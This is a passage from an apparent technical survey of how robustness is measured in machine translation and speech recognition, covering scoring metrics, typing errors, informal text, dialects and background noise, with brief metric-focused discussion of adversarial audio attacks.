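METEOR is a word-matching score that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. chrF was clearly best on the French side, but its small lead over METEOR on the English side was not statistically significant. Even a correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the human ratings.

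The correlation for chrF also varied by attack: 0.599 for free substitution, 0.606 for nearest words and 0.383 for letter swaps. The low figure for letter swaps is awkward because they were the only attack with an average S above 1 for every model and language pair. By METEOR, nearest-word substitutions preserved the source better than letter swaps did in German and Czech, but not in French.

Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78, which gives evaluators a practical reference point. A pair above 78 can still differ in meaning, since a single short word such as "not" barely changes the score of a long sentence. Evaluators can replace chrF with a better measure of meaning without changing the criterion. To score a targeted attack, they can replace s_tgt with a check for the keyword that the attacker wanted.

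### Degradation curves and COMET-slope

For random noise, researchers usually want to know how quickly quality falls as the noise increases. Peters and Martins translate a test set with an increasing share of corrupted words and plot the translations' COMET score against that share. A flatter degradation curve means a more robust model.

To compare many models and languages, they reduce each curve to one number, the *COMET-slope*. Let pᵢ be the share of corrupted words at noise level i, and cᵢ the change in COMET from the same model's score on clean text. They fit a straight line through the origin, with no intercept, because the change at zero noise is zero by definition. Least squares gives

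slope = Σ pᵢcᵢ / Σ pᵢ²

If a model loses 4 points with 20% of the words corrupted and 8 points with 40%, the slope is (0.2 × −4 + 0.4 × −8) / (0.04 + 0.16) = −4 / 0.2 = −20. If the loss stayed linear, the model would lose 20 points with every word corrupted. Slopes in the experiments ranged from about −1 to −77.

Real curves may bend, which the slope doesn't show. Suppose one model loses 10 points at 50% noise and still only 10 at 100%, while another loses 2 points at 50% and 14 at 100%. Both have a slope of −12, although the first model loses five times as much at 50% noise. The formula also weights each noise level in proportion to pᵢ², so with ten levels from 10% to 100%, the three lightest get less than 4% of the total weight. Ordinary text is at the light end of this range. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that about 2% of the English words in a collection of Reddit posts are misspelled.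 The slope is a good summary of a stress test, but results at low noise levels are a better guide to everyday use.

Peters and Martins always give COMET the clean source sentence, even though the translation system received the noisy one. The user wants a translation of what the writer meant. If the system copies the misspelling "lwoer" into its output, a scoring model given "lwoer" in the source may treat the copy as faithful, while one given "lower" can recognise an untranslated word. Typing errors might also make COMET itself less accurate, so with a noisy source, a drop in the score could come from either the translation system or COMET.

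### Scoring without reference translations

Real social media text rarely comes with translations. Peters and Martins used a collection, mostly of Twitter posts, in which annotators had written a corrected version of each post but nobody had translated it. They translated both versions and compared the results. Write x_n and x_c for the noisy and clean sources, and y_n and y_c for their translations. One measure, which they take from earlier work by Antonios Anastasopoulos, is

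faux-BLEU = BLEU(y_n, y_c)

with the translation of the clean text standing in for a human reference. Faux-COMET does the same with COMET. Both measure consistency, not quality. A system that translated every sentence as "Hello" would get a perfect faux-BLEU score, and one that found a different but equally good wording for the noisy version would lose points. Comparing two outputs directly does have an advantage over Michel and colleagues' clipped score: it would have registered the loss of "July".

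Their other measure is the difference in estimated quality,

ΔQE = QE(x_c, y_c) − QE(x_c, y_n)

where QE is COMET-Kiwi, the version of COMET that needs no reference. A value near zero means that noise hardly affected the estimated quality, and a large positive value means that it did harm. Both terms use the clean source x_c, which matters even more here because the source is the only standard against which the scorer can judge the output. ΔQE tolerates rewording, but it is also near zero for a system that translates clean and noisy text equally badly.

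The measures can disagree about the same outputs. For German posts translated into English, NLLB, an encoder-decoder model that covers 202 languages, had a higher faux-BLEU than Tower, an LLM tuned for translation (75.8 against 74.6). But Tower lost less by ΔQE (2.18 points against 2.70) and had the higher faux-COMET. NLLB also had the higher faux-BLEU, and Tower the smaller ΔQE loss, for translation between Spanish and English in both directions. Peters and Martins take this to mean that NLLB keeps more of the same words under noise while Tower keeps more of the meaning. Meaning matters more to a user, so ΔQE is the more relevant measure if COMET-Kiwi can detect changes in meaning. COMET-Kiwi did poorly at choosing among several good translations of one sentence, but averaging its scores over hundreds of sentences is less demanding.

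### Signal-to-noise ratio and relative decibels

In audio, the size of a perturbation is easier to define, but the literature uses two scales that are easy to confuse. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise over the whole clip:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. At 0 dB, speech and noise are equally powerful. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power and ten times the amplitude, and at 40 dB it has 10,000 times the power and 100 times the amplitude. A higher SNR means quieter noise, so an attacker who must stay quiet has to keep the SNR above a floor. The largest perturbation allowed at a given SNR has size ‖δ‖ = 10^(−SNR/20) · ‖x‖, which is 1% of ‖x‖ at 40 dB and 32% at 10 dB.

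Carlini and Wagner use relative decibels, which compare the loudest single sample of the perturbation with the loudest single sample of the recording:

dB_x(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x), where dB(x) = 20 · log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

Quieter perturbations have more negative relative levels, but reversing the sign does not give the SNR. Suppose a five-second clip has samples with a root-mean-square size of 1,000 and a peak of 10,000. A perturbation that moves every sample up or down by 100 has a relative level of −40 dB but an SNR of only 20 dB, because speech is far below its peak most of the time while the perturbation stays the same size throughout. A click that changes one sample by 1,000 is louder than that perturbation by relative level, at −20 dB, but much quieter by SNR, at 49 dB.

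Neither number measures whether a person would hear the change. Researchers need listening tests for that, like those of Qin and colleagues. In their comparison of architectures, Olivier and Raj treat 20 dB as the level at which noise stops disturbing comprehension and 30 to 40 dB as imperceptible, but warn that these are approximations. Audibility also depends on where the noise falls, but both scales give one value for the whole clip, so a perturbation that speech would cover counts the same as one that fills a silent pause.

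### The normalised scores of Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) combines results from 114 test conditions, most of them at four levels of severity. The conditions range from echo and background music to adversarial attacks, and they vary widely in difficulty. The basic measure is *WER degradation*, the WER under a given condition minus the WER on clean speech. The WER for a dataset is the total number of errors across all clips divided by the total number of reference words, so long clips count for more than short ones.

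Shah and colleagues divide each of these differences by an estimate of how much the condition harms the sound, because a plain average would depend mainly on the harshest conditions, where every model fails. The estimate comes from DNSMOS, a neural network, and PESQ, a signal-processing program, which both predict the quality rating a listener would give. The researchers reverse the sign of each program's score so that higher means worse sound, and rescale the scores to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The mildest treble boost scores 11.6 and the loudest white noise 100.9, so ten extra errors per hundred words count almost nine times as much under the treble boost. This weighting is sensible, since errors on nearly clean speech are harder to excuse.

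But the result depends heavily on the two quality programs, which often disagree. For slightly slowed speech, PESQ gives a degradation score of 85.7, about the same as for the loudest white noise, while DNSMOS gives 17.6, among its mildest scores. Switching from one program to the other would change the weight of that condition nearly fivefold. The rescaling also allows scores close to zero, and dividing by them inflates the result.

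Sound quality is a doubtful measure of how difficult accented speech is, because Shah and colleagues deliberately chose clean recordings of it. On accented Spanish, Nvidia's recogniser Canary made 205 more errors per hundred words than on the clean audiobook recordings, and normalisation raised this figure to about 700. Canary's normalised average over the seven Spanish categories was 120, but it would have been about 24 without accents, so a single average can hide that a model does well in six categories and fails badly in one.

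For computed attacks, Shah and colleagues report WER degradation at set SNRs from 10 to 40 dB, without normalising it. An attacker computes a different perturbation for each model, so each model's audio would receive a different quality score, and dividing by that score would favour some models for reasons unrelated to their errors. Keeping the two kinds of test apart proved important, because the models that did best on ordinary disturbance were mediocre under attack. The main text gives 10 to 40 dB for environmental noise but the appendix gives 0 to 30 dB, so comparing other results with theirs requires checking the noise levels in the released data.

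### Exact success and word error rate

The usual measure of an untargeted attack on a recogniser is the WER against the correct transcript, and a higher WER means a stronger attack. Above about 100%, differences in WER mean little, because a recogniser that outputs nothing scores exactly 100% and one that outputs a stream of invented words scores more, though both transcripts are useless.

For a targeted attack, researchers measure the WER against the attacker's sentence, where a lower WER means a stronger attack, or count how often the output matches that sentence exactly. When Olivier and Raj ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 clips, a recurrent CTC model's output had a WER of 4.6% against the target, and 91% of its outputs matched exactly. For a recurrent model with a decoder, the figures were 17% and 66%. In the second case, two thirds of the attacks probably succeeded completely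 and the rest got about half of the words wrong, but the WER alone could suggest a near miss on every clip.

The right measure depends on what the attacker needs. If a voice assistant must receive "open the front door", "open the front daw" may do nothing, so it is fairer to count only exact transcriptions as successes. If the aim is to insert an insulting phrase into automatic captions, one misspelled word hardly matters.

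An exact match also means little unless the perturbation's loudness is limited, since an attacker could record the target sentence and play it over the original. In their work on Whisper, Olivier and Raj say they count a targeted attack as successful only if its SNR is above 30 dB. But the successful attacks on the large model averaged 26.6 dB, so the 82% success rate they report for that model must include perturbations louder than the stated limit.

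### How text normalisation changes the result

The rules for standardising transcripts before computing WER have a large effect on the result. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), the average WER over all datasets was 21.8% on raw text, 11.3% after removing capitals and punctuation, and 10.2% with a fuller set of rules. If two robustness studies use different rules, the resulting difference in WER can be larger than the effect of the noise they are testing.

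Numbers are especially troublesome. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) shows that the English text-normalisation rules released with Whisper, which many other evaluations reuse, can cause a perfect transcript to be scored as wrong. The rules change the reference "It's twelve twenty-five" to "it is 1225" but the output "It's 12:25" to "it is 12 25", which counts as two errors against a three-word reference. In a more contrived case, the rules merge a spoken list of five numbers into one in the reference but leave the five separate in the recogniser's output, which gives a WER of 500%.

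Even correct normalization rules change the denominator of the word error rate, which is the number of words in the reference. Written as digits, 1984 counts as one word, but spelled out it is one word in German, three in English and six in French. Converting it to digits therefore shortens an English or French reference, so each remaining error raises the rate more.

The choice of text normalisation rules can reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on the Polish part of VoxPopuli, a multilingual speech collection, once normally and once with a prompt that led it to write numbers as words. The prompted version had a lower WER (7.5% against 7.9%) when the reference also had written-out numbers, but a higher one (7.2% against 7.0%) after they converted the numbers in both the output and the reference to digits. The prompt had slightly harmed recognition, and its apparent benefit came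 from matching the format of the reference. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) tested Whisper on cockpit recordings. The large model had a lower WER than the faster Turbo version on raw text (68.5% against 70.2%) but a higher one after basic normalisation (52.2% against 49.5%).

Text normalisation rules can also hide real errors. According to *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024), Whisper's rules for languages other than English delete the vowel signs of Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and several other languages along with the punctuation. If noise made a recogniser confuse two Hindi words that differ only in a vowel sign, the WER would not rise.

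WER degradation subtracts the WER on clean speech from the WER on noisy speech, so a formatting error that occurs in both cancels out. This avoids these problems only if noise doesn't change the format and the words wrongly counted as errors are still recognised correctly. Shah and colleagues remove only capitals and punctuation, so a recogniser that writes "12" for "twelve" already has an error on clean speech. If noise then makes it write "20", the error count doesn't change, and the test misses the recognition error.

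### How clean accuracy distorts comparisons

A model that already makes many errors has fewer correct outputs for noise to spoil. Suppose noise raises one recogniser's WER from 2% to 8% and another's from 10% to 17%. The first is slightly more robust by subtraction, since its WER rises by 6 points and the second's by 7. The second looks far more robust by ratio, since its errors increase 1.7 times and the first's increase four times. Yet the first still makes fewer than half as many errors as the second in noise.

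Shah and colleagues tested Spanish recognisers with a universal perturbation, one fixed sound added to every clip. It raised the word error rate (WER) of a small Wav2Vec model by 10.0 points and that of Whisper's large model by 13.7, so Wav2Vec counts as more robust by this measure. But Wav2Vec's WER on clean speech was 25.7% and Whisper's was 5.8%. Under the perturbation they rose to about 36% and 20%, so most users would still choose Whisper.

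Translation measures can also count either relative or absolute losses. Michel and colleagues use the relative decrease so that they can compare language pairs with different clean scores. A loss of 12 chrF points is 26% of the clean score of their weakest Czech–English model and 21% of the clean score of their strongest word-based French–English model. The COMET-slope uses absolute points, and a model with a low clean score has fewer points to lose. Robustness is easiest to compare between models that perform almost equally on clean input. Peters and Martins come close to this, since the oldest and smallest models scored within about 3 COMET points of the best on clean text in seven of their eight translation directions. When the models' scores then differ by tens of points on noisy text, clean accuracy can explain very little of the difference.

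## Misspelled and informal text in machine translation

Translation models that score almost equally on clean text can differ by tens of points when the source contains typing errors. These errors make translations worse by changing the tokens the model receives. Newer models handle them much better than older ones, though researchers only partly understand why. Slang, dialect and mixed languages are a separate difficulty because the writer may have intended every word.

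### How a typing error breaks up a word

Byte pair encoding applies its learned list of merges in order. Suppose the list contains r+e, c+e, i+v, iv+e, i+e, v+e, ce+ive and re+ceive, in that order. These merges turn "receive" into a single token, but a typing error changes the result:

| Typed word | Error | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| receive | none | receive |
| recieve | two letters swapped | re + c + ie + ve |
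| receve | one letter dropped | re + ce + ve |
| teceive | neighbouring key pressed | t + e + ceive |

In "recieve", c is no longer followed by e and i is no longer followed by v, so the last two merges cannot apply and "ce" and "ive" never form. The encoder then looks up vectors for "re", "c", "ie" and "ve", which the model learned mostly from other words, such as "return" and "have". Dropping a letter shortens the word but triples the number of subword units the model has to process. The position of the error also matters. A wrong first letter leaves "ceive" intact, which still helps the model identify the word because few English words end that way.

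Peters and Martins measured this fragmentation on real vocabularies. Their smallest models come from OPUS-MT, a collection of encoder-decoder models that each handle one language pair. The English–French model averaged 1.25 tokens per English word on clean text and 2.71 on text with keyboard errors. Longer sequences take longer to translate, so typing errors slow translation as well as reducing its quality.

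### The results that made typing errors a known problem

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three systems on transcripts of TED talks. Nematus reads subword tokens, char2char reads single characters, and charCNN builds a vector for each word using filters that respond to short runs of letters.

"Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation" (Belinkov and Bisk, 2018) tested four kinds of synthetic noise. The first two changed only words of four or more letters and kept the first and last letters in place. One swapped two neighbouring inner letters, and the other scrambled all the inner letters. The third scrambled all the letters of every word, and the fourth replaced one letter in every word with an adjacent letter on the keyboard.

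They also wanted errors that people really make, but had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations, so they collected errors from records of corrections and built a table of words and their known misspellings. The French errors came from Wikipedia edits, the German from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, and the Czech from essays by non-native speakers.

| German to English, BLEU | Clean | Letter swaps | Keyboard errors | Scrambled words | Natural errors |
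|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus (subwords) | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| char2char (characters) | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| charCNN (words built from letters) | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |

Translations with a BLEU score of 3 are almost useless. The two character-based systems, char2char and charCNN, did a little better than Nematus but also failed badly, so fragmentation into subwords can't be the whole explanation. They had learned from clean text to respond to particular runs of letters, and a swap also breaks those runs, even though it changes only two positions, as in "recieve" for "receive". Keyboard errors look worse than swaps partly because they were applied to every word, while swaps left short words unchanged.

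The problem also affected Google Translate, a commercial system. On text with natural errors, its score fell from 38.7 to 18.6 for German and from 43.3 to 16.7 for French.

Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems on a scrambled German version of a popular internet text about how easily people read scrambled words. The systems failed in two ways. Nematus copied most of what it could not translate, and its output began "Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrant Unievrstilt splashed it kenie Rlloe". The char2char system repeated a phrase about "the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten", which has no basis in the source. A German speaker who did not know the text translated it without trouble.

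Natural errors did less damage than swaps, although they are more varied. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. About a third spelled the word as it sounds, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out a letter, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". The four synthetic rules produce errors of these kinds only by accident.

The main weakness of the experiment is the amount of noise. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word for which their table held a misspelling, which affected 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech. The German table listed only 1,344 words, but they are common enough to make up 40% of the text. A 20-word German sentence would contain about eight errors, which is closer to a beginner's dictation than to a hurried message. Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of altered words and reported substantial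 losses from small amounts of noise, but their best-known figures come from the test in which they replaced every word they could.

### What people write on Reddit

Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, collected English, French and Japanese comments from Reddit and paid professionals to translate them, which gave about 1,000 test sentences in each of four translation directions. To find noisy comments, they looked for unknown words (in English and French) and for lines to which a language model trained on clean text assigned very low probability.

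Even after this selection, a spelling checker found only 2.18 errors per 100 English words. That is about ten times the rate in a standard news test set (0.21) but about one eighteenth of the rate in Belinkov and Bisk's German experiment. Unselected comments probably contain fewer errors.

The other differences from standard text are harder to count. Michel and Neubig list grammatical slips ("a tons of"), spoken forms ("wanna", or French "chais pas" for "je ne sais pas"), internet slang ("tbh" for "to be honest"), dialect, emojis, masked swear words and switches between languages ("This is so kawaii"). *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a 2025 survey, describes MTNT as the only public resource its authors know of that is devoted to natural misspellings. That description doesn't quite fit, since about 98% of the English words in MTNT are spelled correctly.

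One translation model scored 33.5 BLEU on English–French news and 21.8 on Reddit comments. From French to English, the score fell from 28.9 to 23.3. BLEU scores on different test sets are only roughly comparable, but the translations of the comments were plainly bad. One comment reads "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?", which means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" In the model's translation, the writer doesn't know "what is going on in the metro" and calls this "a serious matter". The French sentence has no spelling mistakes, but it is hard to translate because it uses a colloquial expression and a loose, spoken word order.

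The model was trained on European Parliament proceedings and news commentary, so its translations were too formal. It used "do not" where the reference had "don't", and too rarely used "tu", the informal French word for "you". Fine-tuning it for one pass over Reddit comments raised the English–French score from 21.8 to 29.7, which suggests that much of the original gap came from unfamiliar style and vocabulary. The model still mistranslated the sentence about the underground, so the score remained a poor guide to performance on hard cases.

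The organisers of the yearly WMT competition built a robustness task on this collection, described in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019), and it became a standard benchmark. Researchers therefore had two very different tests that were both called robustness tests, one full of misspelled words and the other mostly made up of correctly spelled words used informally.

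### Later models lose much less

Peters and Martins revisited typing errors after much of translation had shifted to large multilingual models and LLMs. They compared OPUS, whose English–French model has 233 million parameters, with NLLB (3.3 billion), Tower (7 billion) and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size. The table gives each model's COMET score on clean text and its COMET-slope, the estimated change in score if every word contained an error.

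| English to French | Clean COMET | Letters swapped | Letter dropped | Letter doubled | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

On clean text, about one point separated the best model from the worst. With swapped letters, OPUS lost about 16 times as many points as GPT-3.5. OPUS was the least robust model for all four kinds of error and all eight translation directions. Doubled letters, which keep all the original letters in order, hardly affected the three larger models but still ruined OPUS's output.

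The language of the source also matters. Tower's slope for swaps was −19.4 from English to German but −28.5 from German to English, and the same pattern held for French, Portuguese and Korean. Since the errors are always in the source, Tower evidently handles errors in English better than errors in German. GPT-3.5 was clearly weak only when translating from Korean, where its slope for swaps was −20.9. Its slope was never worse than −6.8 from the other languages.

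Robustness can make translation errors harder to notice. As the number of swaps in French sentences grew, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English. A reader who doesn't know French has no warning when such a translation is wrong, whereas OPUS's failures are easy to spot.

### What might explain the improvement

OPUS may be less robust because it is at least 14 times smaller than the other models, or because it is the only one of the four trained on a single language pair. Peters and Martins tested both explanations on two more multilingual encoder-decoder models of nearly the same size, NLLB-1.3B and M2M-1.2B. With swapped letters, NLLB-1.3B performed much like the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB, while M2M-1.2B degraded nearly as much as OPUS. Neither size nor training on many languages is therefore enough to make a model robust. Size may still help, because a 600-million-parameter NLLB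 fell between NLLB-1.3B and M2M-1.2B.

Better tokenisation doesn't explain the differences in robustness either. Keyboard errors raised the number of tokens per English word by 117% for OPUS, 57% for NLLB, 74% for Tower and 80% for GPT-3.5. If fragmentation determined robustness, NLLB would be the most robust of the four, but GPT-3.5 lost only about a third as much translation quality as NLLB.

Korean is a stricter test. Tower and GPT-3.5 split even clean Korean text into very small pieces, so an error changes fewer of them. With a swap in every word, the overlap between clean and noisy token sequences was 50% for Tower, 40% for GPT-3.5, 28% for NLLB and 22% for OPUS. Tower had the highest overlap, but its translations into English deteriorated faster than NLLB's.

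The main remaining explanation is training, including how much text a model was trained on, what kind, and how it learned from it. A model trained on thousands of instances of "recieve" can learn what "re + c + ie + ve" means, just as it learns any other word made of four tokens. None of the open models was trained with a technique designed to make it robust, so any such learning was a by-product. This explanation is plausible but untested here. NLLB-1.3B and M2M-1.2B differ in several ways, OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-3.5, and Peters and Martins leave the cause open. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models on text with and without natural errors.

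An experiment on Indonesian gives another reason to doubt that model size alone determines how well a system handles noisy text. In *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Supryadi, Pan and Xiong (2024) translated 1,001 noisy Indonesian tweets into Chinese with four versions of NLLB. Two had 1.3 billion parameters, but one of these was distilled, meaning it was trained to imitate a larger model. In human assessment, the distilled version scored 5.5 and the other 10.7, where higher is better. The version with 3.3 billion parameters scored 12.2, so more than doubling the size made less difference than the training method. However, the tweets had no clean versions, so these scores also reflect how well each model translates Indonesian in general.

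### From typing errors to social media

The larger models also have an advantage on informal text, though a smaller one. On the English–French part of MTNT, OPUS scored 77.5 COMET, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. GPT-3.5 therefore led OPUS by 3.8 points, compared with 1.1 on clean text.

If 2.18% of the words are misspelled and the slopes for swapped letters apply, misspelling lowers OPUS's score by roughly 1.5 points and GPT-3.5's by roughly 0.1. This difference accounts for about half of the 2.7 points by which the gap between them widened. Slang, style and subject matter probably account for most of the rest.

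Peters and Martins isolated the effect of non-standard words more directly with MultiLexNorm, the collection of mostly Twitter posts with corrected versions. About 6.9% of the English words were non-standard. The table compares the measured loss in estimated quality, ΔQE, with the loss predicted at this rate from the slopes for swapped letters.

| English to German | Predicted from letter swaps | Measured on social media posts |
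|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| NLLB | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Tower | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The two columns come from different versions of COMET, so small differences mean little. The models rank in the same order in both, which supports using artificial typing errors to rank models. But GPT-3.5 lost about four times as much on real posts as predicted from the letter swaps. A model that can unscramble almost any word may still mistranslate an abbreviation, because an abbreviation leaves out many of the letters that a scrambled word keeps. Tests with swapped letters therefore probably make the best models look more robust than they are on real posts.

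### Typing errors in more recent language models

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open LLMs with up to 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. The tasks were translation, answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and solving mathematical problems.

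MulTypo is a program that imitates typing errors on the keyboard of each language. It replaces a letter only with its neighbour in the same row, and swaps two letters only if different hands would type them. It picks long words more often than short ones and never changes the first letter of a word. People judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these errors to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the program ignored the keyboard.

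A comparison of sources of error used one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on sentences in English, French, German and Hindi. The figures are the model's average translation scores.

| Typing errors per 100 words | Keyboard-based errors (MulTypo) | Random errors | Errors from Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.4 | 35.5 | 35.2 |
| 40 | 31.4 | 30.2 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 29.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

At ten errors per 100 words, several times the rate on Reddit, the source of the errors made no real difference. At 70, keyboard-based errors did much less harm than random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained realistic errors, which would fit the explanation based on training data. But errors from Wikipedia edits, which real people made, harmed translation the most. Some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so part of the measured loss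 may come from correct translations of sentences whose meaning had changed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for or against that explanation.

Averaged over all tasks, the largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its score at ten errors per 100 words and the smallest lost 9.9%. Qwen showed no such trend, with losses of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from the smallest model to the largest. Extra training to follow instructions raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust. As with Tower, errors lowered scores less in translation from English than in translation into English. Errors in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali also tended to lower scores more than errors in English, French or German, so speakers of languages with less training text, who already get worse translations, also lose more quality when they mistype.

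When people translate with an LLM, they can make typing errors in the instruction as well as in the text to translate. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, left the source text clean and corrupted only the instruction, producing requests such as "Tranzlate dhiss". They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs.

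Spelling errors in the instruction did the most harm, while clumsy or casual phrasing did little. The models still mostly translated well, but they more often added unwanted text or answered in the wrong language. The choice of instruction mattered more than nearly all realistic errors in it, and short instructions were the least affected by errors. With one short instruction, realistic misspellings had no measurable relation to translation quality. Careless writers would therefore gain more from keeping the request simple than from checking its spelling.

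These experiments all used models well behind the best of late 2026. Even a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 would lose less than one COMET point with swapped letters in a tenth of the words, if its slope holds at that level. Ordinary typing errors in widely spoken languages therefore probably have little effect on the strongest current systems. This is less certain for languages with little training text. *Lius* (2026) gives a few examples from its model for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. The model recovered the sense of the mistyped "emudian" ("then"), but when whole words were missing it sometimes inserted unrelated ones.

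### Slang, dialect and mixed languages

Dialect counts as a perturbation only in the sense that a dialect sentence and its standard equivalent should have the same translation, not because dialect is a mistake. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) measures robustness by dividing a model's translation score on dialect by its score on the standard language. It also explains why translation is a demanding test of understanding. If a user writes that they ate something today and uses a dialect word for the food, a chatbot can reply "Was it good?" without knowing the word, but a translator has to know what the user ate.

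Models are often better at translating from dialect than into it. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested LLMs on 16 varieties of Arabic, including the standard language used in news and formal writing. Most models translated dialect into English well. When translating from English, many produced standard Arabic even when the prompt named a dialect.

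Prompt wording strongly affected models that could write dialect. GPT-4.1-mini scored 6.0 BLEU against Egyptian references when asked for Arabic and 23.6 when asked for Egyptian Arabic. Its score for Tunisian rose only from 2.6 to 7.6. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a poor translation, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a good translation may match few words of the reference.

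Jon and colleagues had people rate 100 Egyptian Arabic translations from each of four models. The European model EuroLLM scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy but only 36 for using the dialect, because it conveyed the meaning in the wrong variety of Arabic. GPT-4.1-mini scored 96 for both. The automatic metric COMET did not help detect EuroLLM's problem, because it gave standard Arabic higher scores even when the reference was in dialect. The test sentences have been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them, and their true performance may be lower.

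Results for other languages are similar. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) reports that some models, when given no examples in the prompt, succeeded at writing Korean dialect only 2% of the time and mostly wrote something close to standard Korean. Because a dialect sentence shares most of its words with the standard one, scores based on matching words can be higher for an unchanged sentence than for a real but imperfect attempt at the dialect.

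Models also translate less reliably where training text is scarce. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) tested models including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, which they treat as a dialect of Bangla. All the models had trouble with words specific to Sylheti, and a prompt with more context about the language improved the results. For Vietnamese, *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes earlier work in which rewriting dialect as standard Vietnamese improved translation, so the translation systems had not handled both equally well.

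The letters of a typing error such as "recieve" and the words around it contain nearly everything a model needs to recover "receive". But the spelling of an unfamiliar word, such as a Sylheti word the model has never seen, may reveal nothing about its meaning. More training text or an explanation in the prompt can supply the meaning, but making the model better at correcting misspellings can't.

There is less evidence on text that mixes languages. Supryadi and colleagues labelled their Indonesian tweets for ten kinds of noise, and a single tweet could combine a Sundanese word, a Hokkien pronoun, an uncapitalised country name and an emoji. Such combinations are realistic, but they make it hard to tell which element caused an error. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) isolates the effect of mixing by comparing mixed-language questions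 with their English originals, but it tests question answering rather than translation.

A translation of slang can get the meaning right but the tone wrong, for example by turning a furious comment into a polite complaint. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) tested models on more than 10,000 samples in five language directions and found that they often lost the tone and style of the original, especially in emotional posts.

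How much of a text's roughness to keep in translation is partly a matter of choice. Supryadi and colleagues told their human translators to correct grammatical errors, keep emojis and translate slang consistently. A novelist quoting the same tweets might want the bad grammar kept, while a company sorting complaints might want plain standard Chinese. Any reference-based score penalizes a model for handling these features differently from the reference translator, even if the model interpreted every word correctly.

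## Background noise, rooms and accents in speech recognition

Traffic noise or an echoing hall changes nearly all of a speech recogniser's input, whereas a typing error changes only a few letters in a sentence. Current systems cope well with steady noise at everyday levels, but overlapping voices, distant microphones and unfamiliar ways of speaking still greatly reduce their accuracy.

### How each disturbance changes the signal

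Noise adds to the speech. If x(n) is the clean recording at sample n and v(n) is the noise, the microphone picks up

y(n) = x(n) + v(n)

Steady noise, such as the sound of a fan or an engine, constantly adds energy to the same frequency bands. It masks quiet consonants such as "f" and "th" at much lower volumes than it masks vowels, and it fills the gaps between words. A competing talker adds more speech, and a single frame of audio doesn't show which voice the user wants transcribed.

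In a room, sound reaches the microphone directly and then again after bouncing off the walls, so the recording is a sum of delayed copies of the speech. *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models* (2025) gives the standard formula, a convolution:

y(n) = Σₖ h(k) · x(n − k)

Here h is the room impulse response, which is what the microphone would record after one sharp click. Suppose a single reflection is half as strong as the direct sound and travels 17 metres farther. It arrives 50 milliseconds late, or 800 samples at 16,000 samples a second, so y(n) = x(n) + 0.5 · x(n − 800). With a new frame every 10 milliseconds, each vowel reappears five frames later on top of whatever sound follows it. A real room produces thousands of reflections, which can take a second to die away. Speaking louder doesn't help, because the reflections get louder too. Late reflections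 do the most harm, so the ratio of energy arriving in the first 50 milliseconds to energy arriving afterwards predicts recognition errors better than the total decay time.

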